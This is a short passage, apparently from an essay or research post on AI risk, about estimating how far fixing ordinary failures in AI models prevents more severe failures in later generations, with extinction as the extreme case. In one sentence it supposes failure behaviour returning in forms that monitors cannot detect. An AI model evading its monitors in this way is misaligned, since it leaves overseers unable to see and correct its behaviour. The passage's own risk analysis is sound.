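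Researchers could then track the effects of those fixes in stronger models. *f* is probably large if removing the cause of an ordinary failure also prevents more severe ones in the next two or three generations, and probably small if each generation fails in ways that earlier tests gave no sign of, or if the old behaviour returns in a form that monitors can't detect. These results could come only from failures that people survived, so estimating *f* for extinction would still involve a lot of guesswork.
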